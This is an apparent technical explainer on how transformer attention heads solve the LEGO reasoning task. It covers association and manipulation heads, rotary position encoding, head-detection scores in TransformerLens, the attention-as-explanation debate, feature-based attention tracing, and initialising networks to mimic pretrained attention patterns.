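Task 2, with its triangle symmetries, can be solved the same way with more units. If each operation and each value has its own direction, set to 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise, then a unit that computes ReLU(o_g + v_x − 1) outputs 1 only when operation g and value x are both present. 36 such units cover all the combinations. The order of operations causes no confusion because operations and values use separate directions.

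Heads whose weights depend on the symbols could do the multiplication without a feed-forward layer, because an attention weight multiplies the vector that the head copies. For example, one head could copy the value only when the operation is `+`, and another could copy it with the opposite sign only when the operation is `-`. The sum of their outputs would then be the correct result. A head that attends purely by position cannot contribute in this way, since it has the same weights for `+` and `-`.

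The local attention pattern therefore explains only the transfer. Another component must change the sign, and an attention map cannot show where this happens.

### The same pattern in the anchor-function task

In *Anchor Function*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with a different task. Each input is a sequence of nine numbers, one of which is the anchor, 3. The network has to output the number right after the anchor, so the answer to (12, 33, 14, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20, 28) is 42. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, unlike in BERT.

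In a two-layer network that solves this task, the first layer's attention copies every token one position to the right. Because the residual stream keeps the original token, the position after the anchor then holds both the anchor and the answer. The feed-forward layer makes the combined vector at that position nearly orthogonal to the vectors elsewhere. This makes it easy for the second layer's attention to pick out the combined vector and copy it to the last position, where the network gives its answer.

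The shift comes mainly from the position vectors. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed the queries and keys from these vectors alone, the queries lined up with the keys of neighbouring positions. They also replaced the first attention map with an exact shift (ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the predictions remained correct. This intervention is stronger evidence than the picture of a band, because it shows that the shift alone is enough for the first map to support correct predictions.

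The format of the data determines the size of the shift. In another experiment, the anchor 3 again pointed to the next number, and a second anchor, 4, pointed to the number two positions later. A network with two heads per layer learned one head that shifts by one position and another that shifts by two, and both maps were the same for every input. A network trained on LEGO could plausibly learn a shift of three in the same way, which would make the two-step route unnecessary.

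The ablations in this study removed components before training the networks from scratch, so they test what a network needs to learn the task rather than what a trained network relies on. A one-layer network did not generalise at all, but it fitted the task easily once the researchers shifted its value vectors by hand. It lacked an earlier layer to bring the anchor and the answer together.

Each version of the two-layer network was trained five times from different random initialisations. The complete network reached 100% accuracy on training and test data in every run. Without the feed-forward layers, it still reached 100% on training data in every run, but its test accuracy varied slightly. This fits the division of labour above, because the task requires copying a number without changing it.

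A version of the model without residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward layers generalised very badly in all five runs. With its remaining optional parts also removed, including the restriction to earlier positions, some runs reached 100%, though the results fluctuated widely. This stripped-down network used a different mechanism, in which the first layer copies the answer leftwards to the anchor's position. Models can therefore solve the same task in different ways, so an ablation in one version does not establish how another works.

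In a further task, a four-layer network was given ten anchors, numbered 1 to 10, and had to add each anchor's number to the number that followed it. The test used anchor-number pairs that had not occurred in training. The network generalised well for most anchors but did worse for 1, 2 and 10, perhaps because their outputs were rarer in the training data. The good results show that it had learned to combine two tokens and not just to move one, although the experiment did not isolate the role of the feed-forward layers.

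### Position and content under rotary encoding

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then depends on the positions only through the distance between them. Leaving out the division by √d,

```
score(i, j) = Σ_t |q_t| |k_t| cos(φ_t + (i − j) θ_t)
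```

where q_t and k_t are the t-th pairs of the query and key, φ_t is the angle between them before rotation, and θ_t is the rotation per token.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. Each head in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, has 128 pairs. The fastest turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 58,000. Moving one token away from the fastest pair's peak lowers its cosine from 1 to 0.54, so this pair can distinguish neighbouring positions. The slowest pair hardly changes over hundreds of tokens, which makes it suitable for comparing content.

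*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) found purely positional heads in the related model Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer attends to the previous token, and one in the last layer attends to the current token. Such heads relied mostly on the highest frequencies, consistently enough that high-frequency use was a good way to identify them.

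*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives a general test for the two kinds of attention, which swaps two tokens and recomputes the attention scores. The head behaves positionally on that input if every position keeps its score, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. An association head is symbolic in this sense. A manipulation head is positional, with the added condition that it attends to nearby positions.

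Only uniform attention can satisfy both definitions, since a score that stays in place and also moves with its token has to be the same everywhere. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that satisfy the definitions approximately:

```
variance of the scores ≤ mean (positional change)² + mean (symbolic change)²
```

The positional change is how much the score at a position changes when a different token occupies it. The symbolic change is how much a token's score changes when the token moves. Both are averaged over all permutations, so if both averages are small, the head cannot focus on anything.

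The researchers gave real models 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the average attention to each statement before and after the swap. Across the 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B, the positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in later layers symbolic. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the statement relevant to the question came first, and positional behaviour dominated when it came last.

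The same head can behave both symbolically and positionally. Urrutia and colleagues split the scores by rotary frequency and found symbolic behaviour at low frequencies and positional behaviour at moderately high ones. Head 0 in layer 12 had fairly high scores for both. Most of the size of its key vectors was in the low frequencies, which explains its symbolic score, and the rest was spread over intermediate frequencies, where the head was positional.

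At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both, which indicates nearly uniform attention. This seems to conflict with the finding by Barbero and colleagues that positional heads rely on exactly those frequencies. The measurement may explain part of the difference, because averaging over a whole statement smooths out a pattern that repeats every six tokens, and swapping distant statements reveals little about a head that attends only to the previous token. The test is therefore better at finding heads that select a distant position than at finding manipulation heads.

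Experiments on small networks show that the available rotary frequencies limit what a head can learn. Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer networks with a single head and a single rotary angle on two tasks. In one task the last token gave the position of the symbol to retrieve, and in the other it gave a symbol to match. Networks with small angles failed the positional task, and those with large angles failed the matching task.

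Some tasks require a head to use both content and position, such as finding the most recent occurrence of a repeated symbol. One angle was not enough for this task. A head with two angles solved it when one was zero, so that position did not affect content matching, and the other was small enough to favour recent tokens without disrupting the match. BERT's four-part score allows the same combination because the softmax turns a sum of scores into a product. A head that adds a position score to a matching score gives more weight to identical symbols that are nearby.

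### Positional heads in longer inputs

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network with one head per layer and RoPE on two chain-following tasks. In the number task, each number gives the distance to jump back, and the chain ends at a letter. In the letter task, each pair of letters determines which pair to visit next. The number task required both positional and symbolic heads. The positional heads moved the letter one jump at a time, and the symbolic heads preserved it through the remaining layers. The letter task required only symbolic heads.

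In these positional heads, the number at the current position sets the offset, which makes them more flexible than a fixed band. Each number produces a query at a different angle. The keys all point in nearly the same direction, so the identities of the other tokens are irrelevant. The researchers first built this arrangement by hand and then found a similar one in the trained network.

Such heads performed poorly on longer inputs. Adding irrelevant tokens at the beginning lengthened the inputs without changing the distances between the relevant tokens. Accuracy on the letter task remained above 90% up to a length of 850, 53 times the training length, while models barely generalised on the number task.

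Their analysis of heads with a single rotary frequency suggests a reason. The angle per token must be less than about 2π/n to prevent a second peak among n positions. For vectors of length 1, the best position's score then exceeds its neighbour's by at most about 2π²/n², which is 0.077 for 16 tokens and 0.002 for 100. A head with several frequencies can exceed this bound because its cosines can reinforce each other at one offset and largely cancel elsewhere. The trained network had several frequencies available and still failed, so the bound cannot fully explain the failure. Softmax dilution affects both kinds of head, but a positional head with a small lead has less margin to lose.

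Large language models showed a similar gap on one-jump versions of the tasks. Urrutia and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extended reasoning. With 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These tests measured only answers, so they do not show whether positional heads caused the errors.

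## How are such heads found in a trained network?

Zhang and colleagues found the two kinds of head by giving pretrained BERT a LEGO sentence, before any training on the task, and looking at the attention maps of its 144 heads. The body of the paper shows two of these maps, and an appendix shows all of them. One of the two has a band along the diagonal, and in the other each token attends to all other occurrences of the same token.

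Researchers had already seen the band in BERT. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a visual search tool for attention heads, describes one head that attended to the following word in all 50 cases the tool retrieved. The association pattern was less well known, and Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to show its importance.

### What the published maps cover

Every map in the 2022 paper comes from this one model before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The paper claims more broadly that the networks that extrapolate to longer chains "all seem to evolve" heads for association or manipulation. Those networks include ALBERT trained from random weights and pretrained BERT after fine-tuning on LEGO, but the paper contains no maps of either. The maps therefore show only that one network had the patterns before it learned the task, not whether the heads survived fine-tuning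 or whether ALBERT developed any. The mimicking experiments, which build the patterns into a network and measure the benefit, are better evidence that the patterns are useful.

It is also unclear how common the patterns are. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that almost every head implements one of the two. But elsewhere they describe a third pattern, say that the three together account for a considerable portion of the heads, and conclude that many other important heads remain to be understood. They give no counts and no threshold for deciding whether a head fits a pattern.

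They call the third pattern broadcasting. Every position attends to the marker at the start of the input, the marker at the end, or both, so the attention map has one or two bright columns. They interpret the head as sending the content of the markers to all other positions. LEGO doesn't use the markers, but BERT's pretraining relies on them, so the pattern may well matter for ordinary language tasks.

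The same attention map can also come from a head that has almost no effect. A head must put its attention weight somewhere even when no token matches, and if its output-value part shrinks the marker's vector to almost nothing, attending to the marker adds almost nothing to the head's output.

### Scoring a head against a template

A score makes the inspection less subjective. We choose the cells of the map that a head of a given kind should fill, add up the attention weights in them, and compare the total with what uniform attention would give. In the running example, uniform attention gives every position a weight of 1/22, or about 0.045, so a weight of 0.9 from the `a` at position 4 to the `a` at position 16 would be about twenty times the uniform level.

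TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, includes a detector of this type. As its documentation page, *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, explains, the default score is the share of a head's attention that falls on a template T, which has a 1 in every cell the head should fill and a 0 elsewhere:

```
score = Σ A(i, j) T(i, j) / Σ A(i, j)
```

The library has three built-in templates, whose code appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026). The previous-token template has ones just below the diagonal, so it resembles the manipulation band but is much narrower. The duplicate-token template has ones below the diagonal wherever two positions hold the same token. This matches the part of the association target below the diagonal in the mimicking experiments, before normalisation. The induction-head template shifts the duplicate-token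 template by one column to find heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

The detector accepts only templates in which tokens attend backwards. This suits GPT-style models, but BERT needs a template that covers both directions. In the running example, the three transfers between clauses go from position 16 to 4, from 1 to 14 and from 11 to 9. Only the `b` at position 14 gets its value from an earlier position, so a backward-only template would miss the other two transfers.

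A two-sided association template for this sentence has 34 ones among its 484 cells, so a uniform head scores 0.07. A perfect association head can't score 1, because four of the 22 tokens (`d`, `1` and the two markers) have no other occurrence to attend to. If the head puts no weight on the template in those four rows, it scores 18/22, or 0.82.

The total can also be misleading about which symbols the head matches, because equals signs and semicolons account for 24 of the 34 cells. A head that matches only this punctuation, with uniform attention everywhere else, scores 0.38. One that matches only the variables scores lower, at 0.33, even though it is the one that could help solve the task. Scoring the variable rows separately is therefore better.

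Leaving out the start marker, an option in TransformerLens, can also make the score misleading. The code sets the attention on the marker to zero and divides the remaining weights by their sum. If a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the marker, 0.04 on matching tokens and 0.01 elsewhere, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.80, even though the head is mostly broadcasting.

The default score ignores how the weight is distributed within the template. TransformerLens also offers a score equal to 1 minus the average absolute difference between the attention map and the template. This score can distinguish weights of 0.2 and 0.8 from weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the documentation recommends it for precise work. Each row of the template should sum to 1 for this score. Otherwise, if an equals sign correctly gives 1/3 of its attention to each of three other tokens, all three cells count as wrong because the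 template has a 1 in each.

### When a fixed offset looks like matching

For their figure, Zhang and colleagues put the clauses in chain order to make the maps easier to read. In that order, the running example becomes:

`a=+1; b=-a; c=+b; d=-c;`

The two occurrences of `a` are now at positions 1 and 9, those of `b` at 6 and 14, and those of `c` at 11 and 19. The distance between the two occurrences of a variable is always 8, regardless of the chain's length. A head that always attends eight positions back, regardless of which tokens are there, will therefore attend to the definition of every variable and look like a perfect association head on these rows.

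Shuffling the clauses separates the two. The table gives the average attention weight that each head puts on a variable's definition from the position where another clause uses that variable.

| Head | Chain order, 4 clauses | Running example (shuffled) | Shuffled, 12 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the identical symbol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attends 8 positions back | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Attends uniformly | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.016 |

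In long shuffled sentences, the fixed-offset head still succeeds in one case out of twelve, because a clause sometimes directly follows the clause it depends on. Uniform attention is therefore too low a baseline for showing that a head uses the letters. The definition of a variable is equally likely to be in any of the other eleven clauses and always stands at the start of its clause, so a head that has learned the format but ignores the letters can reach an average score of 1/11, or 0.09, almost six times the uniform level. Only a score clearly above 0.09 shows that the head uses the letters. With four clauses this limit is 1/3, so longer sentences make a better test.

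Even when the input is in chain order, punctuation helps distinguish a head that matches tokens from one that looks back a fixed distance. Equals signs are five positions apart, so a head that looks eight positions back from the equals sign at position 12 attends to the `1` at position 4. A matching head attends to the equals signs at 2, 7 and 17. According to the paper, each token in the displayed association map attends to all its other occurrences, which no single fixed offset can produce. The chain order therefore doesn't undermine that example, but with chain-ordered inputs, the variable rows alone would be a poor basis for classifying heads.

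The swap test from the previous section, by Urrutia and colleagues, is a general version of this control. Researchers can also use such scores to track heads during training. In the group's 2026 experiments with one head per layer, the positional and symbolic scores both started high because the untrained heads attended almost uniformly. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. In the number task, positional heads appeared one after another as the network learned chains of one, two, three and four jumps in turn. In the letter task, the network learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, once the symbolic head in the last layer had formed. The timing suggests that the heads help solve the task, though another change in the network at the same time could also explain the improvement.

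### What a map leaves out

One input from the number task shows that a correctly classified head may do nothing useful. The last token was a 2, so the network had to fetch a letter from two positions earlier. The attention maps for the heads in layers 1, 2 and 3 all show the last token attending to that position, but only the layer 3 head copied the letter. It had not yet reached that position when the heads in layers 1 and 2 attended there.

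The same can happen in LEGO when a head attends to a variable's other occurrence before the value has arrived there. Even after the value arrives, the attention map doesn't show whether the head copies the value, the letter's identity, or almost nothing.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* describes two scores that researchers use to identify induction heads. One measures how much the head attends to the expected position in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The other measures how much the head's output raises the score of the token it should copy, compared with other tokens. An equivalent of the second for LEGO would measure how much the head's output at position 4 favours the correct value of `a`. Ablation or activation patching would still be needed to show that later layers use that output.

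The lack of a recognisable pattern is also weak evidence, because networks trained on a task with one obvious procedure can still have very different attention maps. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examines networks trained on correctly nested brackets, where the obvious procedure is to keep a stack of open brackets and match each closing bracket with the most recent one. Networks with the same architecture and training data had very different attention maps for the same sentence, and most of the maps did not look like a stack.

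### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text with an LSTM, a recurrent network, then used a single attention layer to combine the vectors at different positions. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

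Attention weights did not consistently match word importance, and changing them did not consistently change the prediction. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). For one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead and got practically the same prediction.

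Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately made the correlations much higher, around 0.65 on both datasets. This is probably because an LSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into every position, so a weight on the position of "waste" is not a weight on that word alone. The same applies to attention weights in a Transformer after the first layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the constructed weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights separately for each text does not show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding another possible explanation doesn't invalidate it.

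Their experiments showed that some of the original datasets could not settle the question. On news articles, fixing the attention to uniform weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. When a network performs almost as well without learned attention weights, changing those weights will have little effect on its predictions. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the same change lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

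Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a simpler network that processed each word in isolation, using attention weights they supplied. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.753 with the weights the LSTM network had learned. They also trained complete networks to make the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the learned ones, and the simpler network scored only 0.503 with those weights. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On another medical dataset, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the learned ones (0.932 against 0.931).

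The dispute was about which words influenced a prediction in networks with a single attention layer. Finding which of BERT's 144 heads moves a value is harder, because several heads can move the same information and later layers can ignore it. But both sides tested their claims by changing the weights and measuring the effect, and a claim about a LEGO head requires the same kind of test.

### Splitting an attention score into features

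A head's attention score can be split into parts. The four-part score for BERT's first layer separates tokens from positions, but in later layers the residual stream also contains the results of earlier computation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a method for these later layers in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name".

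If feature f has direction v_f and strength a_f(i) at position i, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

```
score(i, j) ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) · (v_f M v_gᵀ) / √d
```

The remaining terms contain a constant and the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Sorting the terms, called query-key (QK) attributions, by size shows which features attract the head's attention. For an association head, the largest term for two matching variables should pair the feature "this token is `a`" with itself.

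To connect attention with its effect, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the influence of a source feature s on a feature t in the next layer:

```
contribution = a_s · a_t · A(i, j) · (v_s W_V W_O v_tᵀ)
```

Here j is the source position and i is the receiving position. The contribution is large only if the head attends to the source and its output-value part turns the source feature into something resembling the target feature. The calculation covers one layer at a time, because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with depth.

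The researchers applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with a second "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". The heads that copied the name responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

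The same prompt gives a reason for caution when identifying manipulation heads from attention maps. Some heads moved information from the first "Aunt" to the adjacent "Sally", so their maps show attention to the previous token. But the largest terms in their attention scores combined a first name at the receiving position with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the position it attended to. At least on this prompt, content contributed to a pattern that looks purely positional. Kamath and colleagues left the influence of position for later work, so the relative importance of content and position is unknown.

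In another example, much of the information about the answer was in the attention pattern. The model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in only the query-side features of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to no. An analysis that takes the attention pattern as given would miss this comparison, because it happens when the heads compute where to attend.

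The method explains attention scores before the softmax, so it does not directly explain why one position received more attention than the others. It also depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues add that their names for heads describe what the heads did on the prompt studied, and that they generally expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts.

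### The same heads on ordinary text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined that expectation with an interactive tool for studying heads on a broad sample of text. A user picks a head with an extreme value on some score, looks at the examples where it attends most strongly, and uses feature attributions to find out why it attends there. The tool also displays the head's queries, keys and outputs as points in a few dimensions, where separate clusters suggest separate behaviours.

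A study of line breaks had already found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from one newline to an earlier one to help calculate the width of a line. On broader text, the same head also joined the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of years such as 1776. The three behaviours formed separate clusters. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, they found strong attention only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that had not appeared in the maps or the attributions.

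One head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on broad text were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find whatever the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention, and the points formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general behaviour, but they could not define it precisely enough to test. They conclude more broadly that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across the full range of text.

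LEGO is a very narrow task. Its tokens are single characters, so testing a head on LEGO can't show whether it also joins the parts of long words. A BERT head that acts as an association head on LEGO inputs may mainly do something else in ordinary English. This doesn't affect explanations of how BERT solves LEGO, but it matters for any claim about why pretraining produced the head.

Controlled inputs can reveal a real mechanism. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any other city. Its query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. In ordinary text, however, many examples of the head's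 behavior did not clearly fit this rule.

One attention pattern made no sense from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The attributions showed that the position of "a" held features related to Zambia, which an earlier head had copied from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

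The same thing could happen in a network trained on LEGO. If an early head copies information about `b` to the equals sign next to it, a later head can look for `b` and attend to the equals sign. The association template would give that attention a score of zero, because a letter and an equals sign are different tokens.

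## Does building the two patterns into a network reproduce the benefit of pretraining?

Pretraining on ordinary text greatly improves BERT's performance on LEGO. In the standard experiment with six supervised variables, BERT trained from random weights did only somewhat better than chance on the next variable, #6, and failed on those after it. Pretrained BERT gave correct answers much further along the chain and learned the task in far fewer epochs.

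Pretraining on ordinary text helps BERT learn the solution from LEGO examples, but BERT still needs enough of them. When Zhang and colleagues used chains of eight clauses and gave answers for only the first two variables, pretrained BERT learned those two but failed to extrapolate to the rest, as did the other networks. When they lengthened the chains to 12, 16 and 20 clauses, still leaving the last six variables unsupervised, pretrained BERT extrapolated better each time.

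Pretrained BERT did just as well when Zhang and colleagues replaced `=` and `-` with arbitrary tokens, so the benefit of pretraining does not come from already knowing what those two symbols mean. It could still come from advantages unrelated to particular symbols, such as better-scaled weights or more useful feed-forward layers.

The researchers hypothesize that the advantage of pretraining comes largely from the association and manipulation heads that BERT acquired from it. Finding such heads in BERT does not show that they cause the advantage, so the researchers built the two attention patterns into a randomly initialized network and measured how much of the advantage this reproduced.

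### The mimicking procedure

The experiment has four steps:

1. Start with a randomly initialised BERT and pick two heads at random in each layer, one for each pattern. This makes 24 of the 144 heads.
2. Generate sequences of random tokens, each drawn independently and with equal probability from the vocabulary.
3. Train the network until the chosen heads' attention maps match the two target matrices. The other heads have no target.
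4. Train the network on LEGO in the usual way, with all weights free to change.

The random sequences contain no clauses, so the network cannot learn the rules of LEGO from them. The loss in step 3 compares each row of a head's attention map with the same row of its target:

```
L = E_x [ Σ_l (1/T) Σ_t ( KL(A_man(l)[t] ‖ M[t]) + KL(A_assoc(l)[t] ‖ S[t]) ) ]

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_j P(j) log( P(j) / Q(j) )
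```

Here x is a random sequence of T tokens, l is the layer and t is the row. A_man and A_assoc are the attention maps of the two chosen heads. M and S are the manipulation and association targets, and each of their rows sums to 1. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The formula averages over the rows of each map, sums over layers and averages over random sequences.

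As written, this loss is infinite. The softmax gives every position some weight, but the targets are zero almost everywhere, so P(j)/Q(j) divides by zero. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss fell to nearly zero, so their code must have swapped the two distributions or replaced the zeros with small numbers. If it swapped them, the loss for the `a` at position 4 in the running example is −ln A(4, 16), because the target puts all its weight on position 16. This loss is about 3.1 when attention is uniform over 22 tokens and 0.11 when the weight on position 16 reaches 0.9.

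Reaching this point took a negligible amount of time compared with pretraining, even for models as large as BERT and ALBERT.

The choice of vocabulary in step 2 matters. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, and in a random sequence of 62 of them, a given token has only a 0.2% chance of occurring again, so the association head would have almost nothing to match. The paper's appendix describes a vocabulary made up of LEGO's own symbols, which avoids this problem. But if the random sequences use only those symbols, the network is trained to match the same tokens that appear in the task, and pretrained BERT had no such training.

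The loss also affects more than the chosen heads' query-key weights. A head in layer 12 can match tokens only if the residual stream at that depth still encodes which token each position holds, and a head can produce a band along the diagonal only if the stream encodes position. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to preserve both kinds of information through the network, which could make LEGO easier to learn even if the chosen heads did nothing useful afterwards.

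However, the loss does not specify what a head copies. An association head that attends perfectly to the other occurrence of `a` still has to learn to copy the value of `a` from training on LEGO.

### How the mimicked networks performed

On Task 1, BERT initialised by mimicking, which had never seen real text, extrapolated significantly better than randomly initialised BERT. Zhang and colleagues present the result as accuracy curves. They write in a caption that mimicking closes the gap to pretraining, but in the main text they say more cautiously that it accounts for much of pretraining's advantage. Mimicking also kept BERT and ALBERT from learning a shortcut that randomly initialised networks tend to find.

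On Task 2, which uses the symmetries of a triangle, pretraining helped even more than on Task 1, and mimicking outperformed pretraining. Part of this benefit may come from easier training rather than better extrapolation, since the randomly initialised networks had trouble fitting even the training labels.

No network extrapolated well beyond one extra variable on Task 2. The mimicked networks started with both attention patterns in every layer, so the patterns alone are not enough for a network to learn a step it can repeat indefinitely. The network must also learn which values to copy and how the 36 combinations of operation and value work, and be able to do this at every layer where a new variable gets its value.

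Accuracies on LEGO vary from run to run, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention repeating the mimicking experiment. The large improvement over random weights is therefore more convincing than the claim that mimicking beats pretraining on Task 2.

### What the comparison leaves open

Two networks with the same architecture received the same LEGO training, and the one first prepared on random tokens to have the two patterns did better. That preparation caused the difference, apart from chance variation between runs.

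This result doesn't show that the trained network still uses the patterns. All weights can change during LEGO training, and the chosen heads may lose their patterns once other parts of the network have learned to solve the task. The result also doesn't show that pretrained BERT succeeds for the same reason, because two different advantages could produce similar accuracy.

Several other starting points would narrow down the explanation:

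| Starting point before LEGO training | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Association heads only, or manipulation heads only | Does the network need both patterns? |
| Heads trained to match an arbitrary sharp pattern | Does any structured attention help? |
| Random weights with the same average and spread as the mimicked weights | Is the scale of the weights enough? |
| Pretrained BERT with the two kinds of head reset to random weights | How much does pretraining help without them? |

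The paper reports none of these comparisons. The other local patterns that worked in mimicking could all be used for manipulation, so their success does not show whether an arbitrary pattern would help. The last comparison in the table would test the hypothesis most directly, because it starts from the pretrained network, whose advantage the hypothesis is meant to explain.

### Fixed patterns instead of learned attention

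Zhang and colleagues also tested the patterns on ordinary text. They built two versions of BERT in which fixed attention maps and convolutions replaced most or all of the learned attention, then pretrained them the same way as BERT.

One of the three fixed maps implements association, with each token also matching itself. The other two broadcast from the start marker and the end marker. The model can compute all three directly from the input tokens and use them in every layer, but it still learns what to copy from the positions they select. A convolution 21 tokens wide replaces the manipulation heads.

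The new versions divide up the work of BERT's twelve 64-dimensional heads as follows:

| Model | Convolution | Fixed heads | Learned heads | Validation loss | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0 | 12 | 1.49 | 88.2 |
| LEGO v0 | 576 dimensions | 3 | 0 | 1.66 | 82.5 |
| LEGO v1 | 384 dimensions | 3 | 3 | 1.47 | 88.1 |

The validation loss covers BERT's two pretraining tasks, filling in hidden words and deciding whether one passage follows another. SQuAD is a question-answering test in which the model marks the answer in a passage. F1 measures how much the marked text overlaps with the correct answer.

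The savings come from not computing attention scores. For an input of 512 tokens, one ordinary head needs 512 × 512 × 64, or about 17 million, multiplications to compute its scores. Applying the convolution to the same 64 dimensions takes 512 × 21 × 64, or about 0.7 million. The fixed heads need no queries or keys. Zhang and colleagues report that v1 is smaller than BERT and faster to run.

LEGO v0 learned quickly at first but then fell behind. Its fixed patterns evidently help the network early in training on ordinary text, but they cannot do everything that BERT's learned attention does. For example, the association map only recognises identical tokens, so it cannot connect "author" with "wrote" when a question asks who the author of a book was and the passage says who wrote it.

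With three learned heads per layer, v1 learned as quickly as BERT at the start and ended with a validation loss 0.02 lower, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs. BERT can therefore do without most, but not all, of its learned attention.

The length of the training sequences increased from 128 to 512 tokens around step 7,000. BERT's training loss jumped at that point, while the loss of the other two models hardly changed. The difference is plausibly due to the models' designs. BERT had not yet trained its position vectors beyond 128, and it had to spread its attention over four times as many tokens. A convolution works the same way at every position, and a fixed association map never gives weight to tokens that do not match.

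The comparison does not show how much the association map contributes. LEGO v1 differs from v0 in both its three learned heads and its smaller convolution, and no version has a convolution and learned heads without fixed maps. Most of v1's success could come from the convolution, which researchers had already shown to be useful in other models.

### Setting the weights by formula

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, cite the mimicking experiment as an inspiration but skip the training on random tokens. Instead, they set the starting weights with a formula based on patterns they saw in pretrained vision Transformers, which divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token.

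In many heads of these networks, the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ has large positive numbers on its diagonal, while the output-value product tends to have negative ones. For small images, Trockman and Kolter therefore start with

```
query-key product    ≈  0.7 Z  + 0.7 I
output-value product ≈  0.4 Z′ − 0.4 I
```

where I is the identity matrix and Z and Z′ contain small random numbers. A standard matrix factorisation then splits each product into the two matrices that the network needs.

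The identity term makes a position attend to positions with similar vectors. When position vectors are built from sine waves, nearby positions have similar vectors, so the term produces a band along the diagonal of the attention map. This initialization therefore resembles manipulation much more than association.

It improved the accuracy of a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, from 86.1% to 90.8%. For a version with six heads instead of three, Trockman and Kolter also tested the parts separately:

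| Starting weights | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Complete formula | 91.38% |
| Attention weights and position vectors from a pretrained network | 91.15% |
| Positive instead of negative diagonal in the output-value product | 89.65% |
| Formula for the query-key part only | 89.17% |
| Complete formula, but random position vectors | 88.70% |
| Sine-wave position vectors only | 87.39% |
| Formula for the output-value part only | 87.23% |

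The LEGO experiment lacks this kind of comparison. The comparison shows that the attention pattern accounts for only part of the gain, because the network also benefits from a suitable output-value part. The paper's text and table attribute the larger loss to opposite halves of the formula, so it is unclear which half matters more.

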